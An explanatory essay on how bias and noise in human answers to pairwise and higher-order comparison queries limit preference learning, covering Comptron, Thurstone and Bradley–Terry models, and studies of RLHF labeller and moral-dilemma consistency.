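# Bias and noise in human answers to comparison queries, and the limits they set on learning from comparisons across many instances

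## What is a higher-order comparison, and what counts as noise or bias in the answer?

A comparison query asks a person which of two options is better. Psychologists have used such queries for about a century to measure impressions that have no natural unit, such as the quality of handwriting, and engineers now use them to teach software what people want. Comparisons are useful because few people can reliably rate how bad a mistake is, but many can tell which of two mistakes is worse. Language models such as ChatGPT are partly trained this way. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) describes how people rank several responses to the same prompt and a program fits a scoring function to the rankings.

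The standard query is about a single case. Bhatia, Bartlett and colleagues (2021), in *Agnostic learning with unknown utilities*, proposed queries that span many cases and proved that a learner (the program that has to learn what people value) can do better with them. Their proof allows for some wrong answers, as long as people are right more often than wrong. Questions about many cases are harder to answer, so their usefulness depends on how often people get them wrong, and in which direction.

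### A classifier that cannot get everything right

Suppose a program in a car sorts roadside images into stop signs and postboxes, but is too simple to get them all right. One setting recognizes every stop sign but mistakes some postboxes for stop signs, while another gets the postboxes right but misses some stop signs. If both settings make the same number of mistakes, counting mistakes gives no reason to prefer either. But missing a stop sign can kill someone, while mistaking a postbox for one makes the car stop unnecessarily.

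Bhatia and colleagues illustrate the same problem abstractly, with three equally large clusters of points and two straight-line rules that each misclassify a third of the points. No number of correct labels can show which rule is better, so the learner needs a person to say which mistakes matter more.

Some vocabulary helps here. An *instance* is one case that calls for a decision, such as one image. A *decision rule* is a function that assigns a decision to every instance; *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) adds the condition that the decision must be permissible for that instance. The *utility* u(x, y) is a number for how good decision y is in instance x, by the lights of the person who answers. Bhatia and colleagues let it run from 0 to 1 and assume nothing else about its shape. With two possible decisions, the right one is the one with the higher utility,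 and the *utility gap* is what is at stake between them:

gap(x) = u(x, right decision) − u(x, wrong decision)

This example uses invented figures and will recur throughout. Let a correctly read stop sign have utility 1.0 and a missed one 0.1, a gap of 0.9. Let a correctly read postbox have utility 0.8 and a misread one 0.6, a gap of 0.2. If half of all images show stop signs and the other half show postboxes, a rule that gets every stop sign right and every postbox wrong has an expected utility of (1.0 + 0.6)/2 = 0.80. The opposite rule has an expected utility of (0.1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.45.

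The *excess risk* of a rule is the expected utility lost by using it instead of the best rule available. If these two rules are the only ones available, the rule that misses stop signs has an excess risk of 0.35. The rule that misreads every postbox has an excess risk of zero, despite its errors, because it is the better of the two.

All of this assumes that utilities add up across instances, which Bhatia and colleagues describe as a common assumption in machine learning, statistics and economics. It does not hold for someone who minds the tenth missed stop sign more than the first.

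### From one image to a whole decision rule

The *order* k of a comparison query is the number of instances it spans. For a query of order k the learner picks k instances x₁, …, xₖ and two lists of decisions for them, y₁, …, yₖ and y′₁, …, y′ₖ. It then asks which list has the larger summed utility, or in symbols, whether

u(x₁, y₁) + … + u(xₖ, yₖ) ≥ u(x₁, y′₁) + … + u(xₖ, y′ₖ).

A *higher-order comparison* is a query of order two or more. The table gives one query of each kind, with the totals calculated from the invented utilities.

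| Order | The question | Utilities to compare |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Here is a stop sign. Is it better to read it as a stop sign or as a postbox? | 1.0 against 0.1 |
| 2 | Here are a stop sign and a postbox. Is it better to get only the stop sign right, or only the postbox? | 1.6 against 0.9 |
| 10 | Here are two stop signs and eight postboxes. Is it better to get only the two stop signs right, or only the eight postboxes? | 6.8 against 6.6 |
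| No limit | Over all the images the car may meet, is it better to use the rule that gets stop signs right or the rule that gets postboxes right? | 0.80 against 0.45 (averages) |

If a person answers queries of order 1 without error, the learner finds out which decision is right for each image, but not how much a mistake would matter. With three possible labels, the learner could also find out that mistaking a stop sign for a postbox is worse than mistaking it for a red signal. It still would not know whether to misclassify stop signs or postboxes if it had to get one of them wrong. A query of order 2 asks the person to make that choice.

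When there are only two possible decisions, any instance that gets the same decision in both lists can be ignored, because it adds equally to both sums. The answer then depends only on the utility gaps of the remaining instances. In the ten-image query, the two stop signs give one list an advantage of 2 × 0.9 = 1.8, and the eight postboxes give the other an advantage of 8 × 0.2 = 1.6, so the list with the stop-sign advantage wins by 0.2. The order of a comparison is the number of places in the query, and the same image can fill more than one place. Comptron, an algorithm that Bhatia and colleagues designed, fills the places with repeated copies of just two instances.

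The highest-order comparison, which Bhatia and colleagues call the ∞-comparison, compares two whole decision rules by their expected utilities. A learner with reliable answers to such comparisons could find the best rule by asking, but the person answering would have to do all the evaluation. Even a small task with a million images would require them to weigh a million predictions at once. There are intermediate orders below this one, and in theory each higher order can give the learner strictly more information.

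### Order is not the number of candidates

Much of the literature uses similar terms for comparisons within a single instance. In a *K-wise comparison*, a person ranks K candidates. Zhu and colleagues analyse the version used to train InstructGPT, a language model from 2022. A program generates K responses to one prompt, and a labeller ranks them without seeing any other prompts. The prompt is the instance and the responses are K possible decisions for it, so the query has order one however large K is. InstructGPT's training procedure splits each ranking into K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four responses give six pairs, all about the same prompt. Even error-free rankings of answers to a medical question and of poems do not show whether the medical question matters more than the poem.

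In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) use "higher-order preference data" to mean choices of the best of three items. They prove that such choices can reveal how the utilities of different items vary together across a population, for instance whether people who like one item tend to like another, which choices between two items cannot. The third candidate provides more information, but the person still picks one item and never adds up utilities.

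*Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (2024) comes closer to a higher-order comparison. It compares one group of responses with another, so a judge must weigh several responses together. But all the responses answer the same prompt, so this is also a query of order one in the sense used here.

### Repeated answers

Suppose Ann and Ben both hold the invented utilities, and each answers the ten-image query twenty times, with long enough breaks to forget the previous answer. The right answer is the list that gets the two stop signs right. Ann chooses it fourteen times, and her six errors follow no pattern. Ben chooses it only three times, because he tends to count mistakes and eight look worse to him than two.

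Ann's errors are *noise*, random error that varies from one answer to the next and averages out over independent repeats. Ben's are mostly *bias*, systematic error that pushes answers in one direction and remains after averaging. He also has some noise, since he departs from his habit three times. The *error rate* η is the probability that an answer to a given query is wrong. Estimated from the twenty answers, η is about 0.3 for Ann and 0.85 for Ben.

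The distinction comes from the science of measurement. The JCGM, an international committee that maintains the vocabulary of that science, defines random error as the component that "in replicate measurements varies in an unpredictable manner", and systematic error as the component that JCGM wording has staying constant or varying predictably. With lengths or weights, random errors go both ways and cancel in the average. A comparison has only two possible answers, so an error can only be a flip to the wrong one, and two flips do not cancel. What repetition can do is let the majority settle. If answers are independent and each is wrong 30% of the time, the majority of 21 answers is right about 97% of the time. If each is wrong 70% of the time, the majority is right about 3% of the time, and further repeats make matters worse. (Both figures are illustrative calculations.)

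The entry for *systematic examination error* in IUPAC's compendium of chemical terms extends the idea to answers that are categories. In its example, the right category is B. The wrong categories C and E appear in both batches of examinations, while D appears in only one, so IUPAC counts C and E as the systematic error. This test is too coarse for a comparison query, because there is only one wrong answer and it will appear in almost any large batch, including Ann's. It makes more sense to ask what changes the error rate. A bias may also be too weak to make most answers wrong. If a habit like Ben's raised someone's error rate from 0.1 to 0.3, most of their answers would still be right, but the proportion of right answers would mislead a learner that draws conclusions from proportions.

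Psychologists often use "noise" more broadly, to include differences between people. In an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Olivier Sibony defines it as unwanted variability in professional judgments and gives the example of two doctors who make different diagnoses, at least one of which must be wrong. Two people who disagree about postboxes, however, may each be right about their own utilities, so their disagreement is noise only if they have the same utilities.

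In Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman observes that one can recognise bias in a single decision but can see noise only in the statistics of many. In comparison queries about values, noise is easier to detect than bias, because a learner can ask the same question again. We can see Ben's bias only because the example stipulates his utilities. A learner that doesn't know them, and sees Ben favour the eight postboxes in seventeen answers out of twenty, would reasonably conclude that he cares more about the postboxes.

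In Bhatia and colleagues' framework, a person answers query q correctly with probability 1 − η_q and incorrectly with probability η_q. The error rate η_q may vary across queries, but it cannot exceed a common ceiling η, which is less than one half. Ann fits this description, but Ben does not. Error in this framework is noise in the sense that enough independent repeats always reveal the right answer.

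### Thurstone's model and the Bradley–Terry model

Many learners use something more specific, a *response model*, which is an assumption about how utilities turn into answers. The oldest in common use dates from 1927, when the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, started from the observation that the same person judges the same pair differently on different occasions. His explanation was that each look at a specimen produces an impression somewhere on an inner scale, and that the impression fluctuates. The specimen's scale value s is its most common impression. The standard deviation σ of the impressions, which Thurstone called the discriminal dispersion, is large for an ambiguous specimen and small for a clear one. The person prefers whichever specimen makes the higher impression at that moment, which gives

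P(1 preferred to 2) = Φ[(s₁ − s₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)].

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and r is the correlation between the two fluctuations. r is positive when a generous mood lifts both impressions, and negative when a contrast effect makes one specimen look poorer beside a fine one. In the simplest of Thurstone's five cases, all dispersions are equal and r is zero. A specimen that wins 70% of the time then lies about 0.74 dispersions above the other.

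Thurstone treated the normal curve as part of the definition of the scale for a single observer, but he admitted that for a group it was an assumption, safe only if prejudices for or against particular features do not split the group.

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry gave their name to the model that now dominates in machine learning. *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025) sets it beside Thurstone's as the logistic counterpart to his normal curve:

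P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s₁ − s₂))).

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a person picks the first of two options is 50% when their utilities are equal, 73% when the first option's utility is higher by 1, and 95% when it is higher by 3. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues place this model and Thurstone's in one family, in which a person draws a random utility for each option and picks the highest. Normally distributed draws lead to Thurstone's model, while independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, lead to Bradley–Terry.

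Under Bradley–Terry, then, the chance of an error depends only on the difference between the options, and it is highest when they are nearly equal and falls as the difference grows. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, lists factors in real data that the model omits, including ambiguity, fatigue, task instructions, raters' expertise and disagreement about values, and attributes the model's usefulness to its simple training objective. Thurstone's dispersions can represent ambiguity, unless the learner sets them all equal. Neither model has a term for bias. If a person consistently overrates something, the excess is added to its score s, and the learner treats it as value.

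If one of these models is true, errors are useful to a learner. Suppose we multiply the invented utilities by 5, a factor that sets how sharply the person discriminates. Bradley–Terry then predicts the right answer about 99% of the time for a single stop sign, which has a gap of 0.9, and 73% of the time for a single postbox. A learner could work out the sizes of the gaps from those percentages without asking about two images together. But this inference requires that the person discriminate equally sharply in both cases. If the stop sign is blurred, the person may answer hesitantly even though the gap is large, and the learner would wrongly infer that the gap is small. Bhatia and colleagues let the error rate vary freely between queries, so their learner cannot make this inference and does not need it.

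To use Bradley–Terry for a higher-order comparison, a learner can replace the scores with summed utilities. On the same scale, the two-image query, with a margin of 0.7, gets the right answer 97% of the time, and the ten-image query, with a margin of 0.2, gets it 73% of the time. The formula does not include the order k, so a ten-image query with a margin of 0.7 would also get the right answer 97% of the time. The model therefore ignores any added difficulty of keeping ten images in mind.

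Bhatia and colleagues warn in their introduction that a higher order could lead to "potentially biased and noisy responses", so a learner might have to trade the amount of information a query can carry against the quality of the answer. They do not include this tradeoff in their theorems and leave it to future work. The ceiling η does not rise with k, and the framework does not cover someone who, like Ben, is usually wrong about a query.

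## Why would a learner want comparisons that span many instances?

Suppose for now that the person answers every query correctly. The learner can then use order-1 queries to find out which decision is right in every instance it asks about. It may still need more than these labels, because some learners cannot act on all their labels at once, like the classifier that cannot get both the stop signs and the postboxes right.

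In the task that Bhatia and colleagues call *agnostic learning with unknown utilities*, the learner has a random sample of n instances and a fixed class of decision rules, such as all the straight lines that could separate two kinds of image. It has to pick a rule from the class with low excess risk, and the rule has to work on new instances as well as on the sample. The learner knows only that the utilities lie between 0 and 1. In learning theory, an "agnostic" learner does not assume that some rule in its class is right everywhere.

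### What order-1 answers leave out

With two possible decisions, a rule's expected utility is the utility of getting everything right, minus the gaps of the instances it gets wrong. The first part is the same for every rule, so the learner only has to compare the second part, which we can call the cost of a rule f:

cost(f) = average over all instances of gap(x) × [1 if f is wrong on x, 0 if it is right]

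The excess risk of f is its risk minus the risk of the best rule in the class. If some rule in the class is right everywhere, its risk is zero however large the gaps are, and order-1 answers are enough to find it. The sizes of the gaps matter only when every rule in the class makes mistakes, because the learner must then choose which mistakes to accept.

The three-cluster example from the 2021 paper shows how much a learner can lose by relying on order-1 queries. The three equal clusters are A, B and C. The first rule gets A wrong, the second gets B wrong, and both get C right. Suppose one person has a gap of 0.6 for every point in A and 0.3 for every point in B (these figures are invented). The first rule then has a loss of 0.6/3 = 0.2 and the second has a loss of 0.3/3 = 0.1, so the second is better. For another person with the two gaps swapped, the first rule is better by the same amount.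 Both people give identical answers to every order-1 query, since they agree on the right decision for every point. Whichever rule the learner picks, its loss for one of the two people will be 0.1 higher than the other rule's, and if the gaps were close to 1 and 0 the difference would be almost a third. A larger sample doesn't help, because the additional answers would also be identical.

In his doctoral thesis, *Learning when Objectives are Hard to Specify*, Bhatia concludes that all existing approaches based on learning from comparisons have "constant regret" in this setting, a loss that does not go away with more data. A learner could try to avoid this loss by estimating the gaps from error rates, as the Bradley–Terry model allows, but that is impossible if the person never errs. The method can mislead even with real people. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*,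 compare a response that corrects an obvious spelling error with one that corrects dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would choose the corrected response in both cases, so Bradley–Terry would assign the two corrections about the same importance.

Whitfill and Slocum also prove that a method for training language models cannot always find the most preferred model if it uses only comparisons within single prompts. Their argument is the same as the one for the three clusters, with prompts as instances and models as decision rules, although they do not cite the 2021 paper. They take two models that differ on two prompts, each better than the other on one of them, and two sets of preferences that agree about which response is better on each prompt but weigh the prompts differently. Both sets of preferences produce the same data, so the method must choose the same model for both, and that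 model is wrong for one of them.

This would matter little in practice if large models could improve on every prompt. Whitfill and Slocum looked for tradeoffs by following 100 validation examples through a training run with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains a model on pairs of responses. Although the overall loss fell, 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. This evidence is indirect, because a higher loss need not mean a worse answer, but it suggests that training improves answers to some prompts at the expense of others. The order-1 data don't show which prompts the labellers would rather sacrifice.

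In the three-cluster example, the learner can find the better rule with a single query of order 2, which asks whether it is better to get a point in A right or a point in B. The clusters are equally large, so the better rule is the one that gets the more important points right. If the clusters have different sizes, the learner also needs to know how much more important one cluster's points are than the other's. Suppose A holds 20% of the points and B holds 50%. The first rule's loss is then 0.2 times the gap in A, and the second's is 0.5 times the gap in B, so the first is better if the gap in B is more than 0.4 of the gap in A. The learner could find out with a query of order 7, which asks whether it is better to get five points in B right or two points in A. When there are many rules and no clear clusters, the learner needs a general way to measure gaps.

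### Measuring the sample is enough

The learner can't measure the gap of every instance that might come up. Since the utilities need not follow any pattern, it also can't predict the gap of a new image from the gaps it has measured. Bhatia and colleagues call it surprising that the learner can still choose a good rule from the utilities of the sampled instances alone.

The learner only has to choose a rule, and it can do that without knowing what is at stake in each new case. For any single rule, the average loss over a large random sample is close to the average over all instances. The sample has to be large enough for this to hold for every rule in the class at once, or the learner might pick a rule that did well on the sample by chance. For example, with 1,000 rules and a sample of 10,000 instances, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees with 95% probability that all 1,000 sample averages lie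 within about 0.023 of the true ones. The rule with the lowest loss on the sample then has an excess risk of at most about 0.046.

A class of straight lines contains infinitely many rules, so learning theorists measure how flexible the class is instead of counting its rules. The unknown utilities don't make the class more flexible, because they only give each instance a weight between 0 and 1, which is the same for every rule. The sample can therefore be about as small as it would be if all mistakes mattered equally, but the learner still has to find the weights.

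### How Comptron finds the gaps

Comptron, the algorithm from the 2021 paper, first makes an order-1 query for each instance to find the right decision. It then uses order-2 queries to find the instance with the largest gap. Each order-2 query asks which of two instances it is better to get right. Comptron then compares the winner with the next instance, so a sample of n instances needs n − 1 order-2 queries.

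The largest gap now serves as a unit of measurement. To measure the gap of another instance x, Comptron fills k/2 places of the query with copies of x and a varying number of places, m, with copies of the instance with the largest gap. One list gets all the copies of x right and the other copies wrong, and the second list does the reverse. The person prefers the first list if

(k/2) × gap(x) ≥ m × largest gap,

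so the answer shows whether gap(x) is at least 2m/k of the largest gap. Comptron chooses m so that each answer halves the range in which the gap can lie. Any places left over hold instances that get the same decision in both lists.

Suppose k = 16 and the true gaps are scaled so that the largest is 1. Each query contains eight copies of an instance whose gap is 0.3, so their gaps add up to 8 × 0.3 = 2.4.

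| Copies of the largest-gap instance | Totals to compare | Are the eight copies worth at least as much? | Range left for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.4 against 4 | No | 0 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 2.4 against 2 | Yes | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 3 | 2.4 against 3 | No | 0.25 to 0.375 |

Comptron stops here because the next step would need two and a half copies. Its estimate is the upper end of the range, 0.375, which is 0.075 too high. In general, the final range has a width of 2/k, so an estimate can exceed the true gap by at most 2/k of the largest gap, or one eighth of it when k = 16.

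The learner never finds out how large the largest gap is, but it doesn't need to. If all the gaps were twice as large, every rule's loss would double and the best rule would still be the best. Similarly, Whitfill and Slocum prove that preferences over language models determine utilities only up to a common multiplier and a constant for each prompt. Neither affects the relative sizes of the gaps.

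The number of queries grows in proportion to n log k. A sample of 1,000 instances with k = 16 needs 1,000 queries for the right decisions, 999 to find the largest gap and three for each remaining instance, about 5,000 in all (own calculation). Raising k to 1,024 makes the measurements 64 times finer and takes about 11,000 queries, so a higher order adds few queries relative to the precision it gains. But this count leaves out the work of answering each query. At k = 1,024, the person has to compare 512 copies of one image with up to 511 copies of another.

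### From measured gaps to a decision rule

Once it has the estimates, the learner computes the cost of each rule on the sample and picks the cheapest. Its choice can be wrong, because the estimates are too high by varying amounts. Bhatia and colleagues bound the damage in their Proposition 1. Write f for the rule the learner picks and f* for the rule that is actually cheapest on the sample. Then

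true cost of f ≤ estimated cost of f ≤ estimated cost of f* ≤ true cost of f* + (2/k) × largest gap × share of instances that f* gets wrong.

The first step holds because Comptron never underestimates a gap, and the second because the learner picked the rule with the lowest estimated cost. For the third, overestimated gaps add to the cost of f* only on instances that f* gets wrong, and by at most 2/k of the largest gap on each. The excess risk on the sample is therefore at most

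(2/k) × largest gap × share of instances that the best rule gets wrong.

Bhatia and colleagues state the proposition with an extra factor of 2 in their main text, but the proof in their appendix shows that this factor is unnecessary. The excess risk on new instances also includes the sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows and does not depend on k.

When some rule is right everywhere, the best rule's share of mistakes is zero. The last factor in the bound is then zero too, so the excess risk on the sample is zero at any order. If the best rule gets only 1% of instances wrong, coarse measurements are enough. Higher orders become valuable when even the best rule makes many mistakes.

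Measurements that are too coarse can lead the learner to pick the worse rule. Suppose cluster A has the largest gap, again set to 1, and holds 17% of the instances, while cluster B has a gap of 0.3 and holds 50%. As before, the first rule gets A wrong, the second gets B wrong, and both are right on the rest. The first rule's loss is 0.17 and the second's is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, so the second is better. But Comptron with k = 16 estimates the gap in B as 0.375, which raises the second rule's estimated loss to about 0.19. The learner therefore picks the first rule, which is worse by 0.02, well within the guaranteed 0.0625. With k = 32, the estimated gap falls to 0.3125 and the second rule's estimated loss to about 0.16, so the learner picks the right rule.

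All of this depends on correct answers. A single wrong answer early in the halving sends Comptron to the wrong half of the range, and it never goes back. Bhatia and colleagues' second version, Rob-Comptron, repeats its queries to guard against random error.

### Why a cleverer algorithm would not help much

Bhatia and colleagues prove that no learner using queries of order k, whether Comptron or a better design, can guarantee an excess risk that falls faster than 1/k. Their proof uses two utility functions that produce the same answer to every query of order k but have different best rules.

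A pair like this is easy to build from road signs, again with invented figures. A missed stop sign has a gap of 0.9 for both Carol and Dev. Carol hardly minds a misread postbox, with a gap of 0.001, but Dev's gap is 0.059. A query of order 16 can compare at most 15 postboxes with a stop sign. For Dev, the postbox gaps add up to 15 × 0.059 = 0.885, slightly less than the gap for the stop sign, so he always chooses the stop sign, as Carol does. When a query involves only postboxes, both want the postboxes right. The learner could ask them every possible query of order 16 without finding any difference.

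Now suppose that one image in 31 shows a stop sign and the rest show postboxes. The rule that misses every stop sign gives both Carol and Dev an average loss of 0.9/31, or about 0.029. The rule that misreads every postbox gives Carol an average loss of 0.001 and Dev 0.057. Carol is therefore better off with the second rule and Dev with the first, each by about 0.028. The learner can't tell them apart, so whichever rule it picks will be the wrong one for Carol or Dev. If it picks by coin toss, each loses about 0.014 on average compared with their better rule.

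A query of order 17 would separate them, because 16 postboxes are worth 0.944 to Dev. But then we could find another pair whose gaps are slightly closer together. Each time k doubles, the loss that a learner cannot rule out falls by about half. The upper bound also halves, so Comptron's guarantee improves at the best possible rate. In this example the guarantee for Carol is about 0.11, four times the unavoidable loss. A better algorithm might reduce that factor.

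These results concern the worst case, and in an easier case a learner can sometimes do much better at the same order. With the three equal clusters, one order-2 answer settles which rule is best, whereas Comptron with k = 2 may overestimate a gap by the full size of the largest one and cannot choose between the rules. Bhatia and colleagues therefore describe an instance-optimal estimator, which makes the best possible use of order-k answers about the particular sample it has. It collects the answers to all possible queries, keeps every utility function that fits them, and chooses for the worst case among those functions. It needs on the order of n^k queries, which is 10^48 for 1,000 instances and k = 16. That is too many to ask, but the estimator shows how much information the answers contain.

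### Comparisons as lotteries

The idea of measuring one gap against another is older than machine learning. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to measure utility through choices between lotteries. In their method, a person chooses between getting an outcome for certain and a lottery that gives the best outcome with some probability and the worst outcome otherwise. The worst outcome has a utility of 0 and the best has a utility of 1. If the person is indifferent when the chance of the best outcome is 30%, the certain outcome has a utility of 0.3.

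Bhatia and colleagues show in an appendix that a query of order k is a choice between lotteries. If one of the k places in a list is drawn at random and the person experiences only what happens there, the expected utility is the sum over the list divided by k, so the list with the larger sum is also the better lottery. A low order limits precision because a list with k places can only express probabilities in steps of 1/k. A learner with 16 places can offer only sixteenths, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern could offer any probability. Comptron's steps are twice as large because it fills half of the places with copies of the instance it is measuring.

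The lotteries also help explain when utilities can be added up. Because a language model produces its responses with certain probabilities, Whitfill and Slocum treat it as a table of lotteries, one for each prompt. They prove that preferences over models have an additive form, with one utility for each prompt and response, exactly when the preferences meet four conditions. The person must be able to compare any two models, and the comparisons must be consistent with one another and free of sudden jumps. The fourth condition, independence, is the demanding one. If someone prefers one model to another, they must still prefer it after both have been mixed in the same proportion with a third. This rules out caring about combinations of responses across prompts. If a person could live with bad advice on either of two prompts but would find bad advice on both intolerable, their preferences violate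 independence, and no set of gaps will rank the models correctly for them.

### Other ways to learn what is at stake

If the learner needs the gaps, it could also ask for them directly. The case for comparisons rests on Bhatia and colleagues' claim that people find it difficult to state utilities reliably. Whitfill and Slocum are more optimistic, at least about money. They asked five labellers how much they would pay to replace one response with another, and collected more than 25,000 answers in total. Each question concerns a single prompt, but the answers share a scale, so the learner can weigh one prompt against another. With enough correct answers it will find the most preferred model, assuming that an extra dollar is worth the same to a labeller however much they have already spent. The payments were also hypothetical, so the labellers lost nothing by naming too high a price.

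In one experiment, Whitfill and Slocum measured what a learner gains from knowing exactly how much better one response is than another. They used a reward model, a program that scores responses, in place of a person. They trained one language model with DPO on which response in each pair scored higher, and another with a modified version of DPO on the difference between the scores. The second model's mean score ended up 50% higher than the first's. It did about as well as the first on pairs with small differences and better on pairs with large ones, as we would expect if some of the first model's training had gone toward differences that hardly mattered. The same reward model supplied the labels and marked the results, which favours the learner that saw its scores. Still, both learners trained on the same pairs with error-free labels, so the advantage came from the sizes of the differences.

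They also ran a small test with people, using pairs of models that differed on only three prompts. The labellers compared the responses prompt by prompt, stated what they would pay, and then said which model they preferred overall, a comparison of order 3. Training on the stated amounts favoured the model that the labeller preferred, or one they considered equally good, in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on the plain comparisons. The two methods favoured the same model in all but 48 cases.

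The learner can also use simpler questions if it knows more about the utilities in advance. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, assume that utility is a weighted sum of known features. Suppose that only danger and delay matter on the road. The learner can then describe two outcomes, one a little safer and the other a little faster, and ask which is better. By adjusting the amounts, it can halve the range of possible weights with each answer, so after ten answers it knows them to within about a thousandth. Ge and colleagues prove that with m features and error-free answers, the number of queries needed grows only slightly faster than m. Once it knows the weights, the learner can calculate the gap of any instance, including those it has never asked about.

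The learner has to choose its own questions for this to work. Ge and colleagues also show that a learner that must take whatever pairs it receives may learn nothing about the weights, even from perfect answers. If one option in every pair is better on every feature, everyone prefers that option whatever their weights. Order-1 queries about road signs have the same problem when the correct reading is better in every respect. A query has to involve a tradeoff to reveal how much something matters. With known features, the learner can build the tradeoff into a single pair of outcomes, but if the utilities can take any form, as in the 2021 framework, it has to compare across instances.

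## How reliable are human answers when the comparison concerns a single instance?

Comptron needs correct answers, and people don't always give them. Researchers have measured human error mainly with order-1 queries, such as which of two chatbot responses is better, or which of two patients should get the only available kidney. In the kidney example, the instance is the pair of patients, and the two possible decisions are to treat one or the other. A higher-order query asks people to combine several such judgments, including any errors in them.

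### The same person, asked again

The most direct way to measure noise is to ask someone the same question twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot responses and repeated some of the comparisons three days later. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of the 75 repeated comparisons. When they had first called one response only "slightly better", the share was 59% (17 of 29).

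These figures can be turned into rough error rates. Suppose a person answers wrongly with probability η each time, independently. Their two answers match if both are right or both are wrong, so

P(match) = (1 − η)² + η².

A match rate of 68% then corresponds to an error rate of 0.20, and 59% to about 0.29 (own calculations). The sample is small, and the true error rate surely varies from pair to pair. Participants could also answer "about the same", which counts as a mismatch.

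The formula also shows why this test misses bias. Ann, who is wrong 30% of the time, would match her own earlier answer 58% of the time. Ben, who is wrong 85% of the time, would match his about 75% of the time. He looks more reliable than Ann because he usually makes the same mistake.

### Repeated kidney dilemmas

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) repeated questions many more times. Their participants saw 60 pairs of fictional patients per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and chose which patient in each pair should get a kidney. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features reordered to make the pairs harder to recognise. Three were easy and three were meant to be controversial. In one controversial pair, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependent and had waited five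 years. The second would gain 20 years, had no elderly dependents and had waited three.

For each repeated pair, Boerstler and colleagues calculated the share of each person's answers that went to the patient they chose more often. In the larger of their two studies, with 52 people, this share averaged 99% or more for the easy pairs and 86% to 88% for the controversial ones. Some people never changed their answer to a controversial pair, while others split their answers evenly. Only five of the 52 gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

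Haste does not seem to explain the changes. On the controversial pairs, people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, in one case 13.7 seconds on average against 9.1. The number of differences between the patients explained little either, since one easy pair differed on all five features, just like the controversial ones. The closeness of the decision was a better predictor. Boerstler and colleagues estimated the weight each person gave to each feature and used these weights to score each patient. On the controversial pairs, the further apart the two scores were, the more stable the answers (a rank correlation of 0.54). Bradley–Terry predicts this pattern, which helps a learner that asks about single instances because the errors are concentrated where a mistake matters least.

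*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, found similar instability among 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Depending on the pair, they departed from their usual choice 6% to 20% of the time. They were most stable when seven features favoured one patient and only one favoured the other. Someone who tossed a coin each time would depart from their "usual" choice only about 34% of the time over six presentations, because whichever patient came up more often counts as the usual choice (own calculation). On the hardest pairs, then, the average participant was more than halfway from perfect consistency to coin tossing.

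| Source | Question | People | Departures from the usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boerstler and colleagues, easy pairs | Who should get the kidney? | 52 | 1% or less |
| Boerstler and colleagues, controversial pairs | Who should get the kidney? | 52 | 12% to 14% |
| Keswani and colleagues | Who should get the kidney? | 404 | 6% to 20% |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Which response would you prefer? | 10 | About 20%, calculated from the match rate |

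Both kidney studies lost many participants. Keswani and colleagues started with 1,410 people, and Boerstler and colleagues recruited 82 for the larger of their studies. People who come back for several sessions and pass the attention checks may be more careful than the average paid labeller, so the figures could overstate reliability.

Some of the changes may also reflect a change of mind rather than noise, in which case averaging a person's answers across sessions mixes two different views. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session and found that the models agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were. Many participants also came to use fewer features. They may have been tired, in which case a learner should rely on their earlier answers, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case it should rely on the later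 ones. Keswani and colleagues point out that the choices alone don't show which explanation is right.

Interviews suggest that people's answers can change because they reconsider what matters or because they lack a consistent strategy. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports interviews in which people explained how they chose which patient should get a kidney. Four changed their minds about whether a feature should count while they were reasoning about it. One of them came to treat weekly working hours as a sign of the patient's quality of life after the transplant. Others had no clear strategy or applied theirs inconsistently from one pair of patients to the next.

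### When people disagree with each other

Developers who train language models on human comparisons, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), have usually reported how often two people agree. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) lists early figures of 73% to 77% for text summaries, 63% for whether chatbot responses are helpful and harmless, and 60% for music. The 63% comes from HH-RLHF, a dataset the AI company Anthropic published in 2022. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 online participants judged pairs from the same dataset and agreed with the original labels only 56% of the time.

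Agreement between people doesn't determine the amount of noise in their answers, so the 63% isn't enough to infer 10% to 15% noise, as Wu does. The formula above would give an error rate of about 25% if everyone had the same utilities and made independent errors equally often, but the rate would be zero if nobody made errors and the disagreement was entirely about values.

Disagreement about values is common. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote when asked how an AI system should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and most other values came up in fewer than a quarter of the answers. Even the people who asked for truthfulness meant different things by it, as some wanted sources, others wanted expert opinion, and some wanted the system to voice unpopular views. Respondents also disagreed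 about whether a chatbot should behave like a human.

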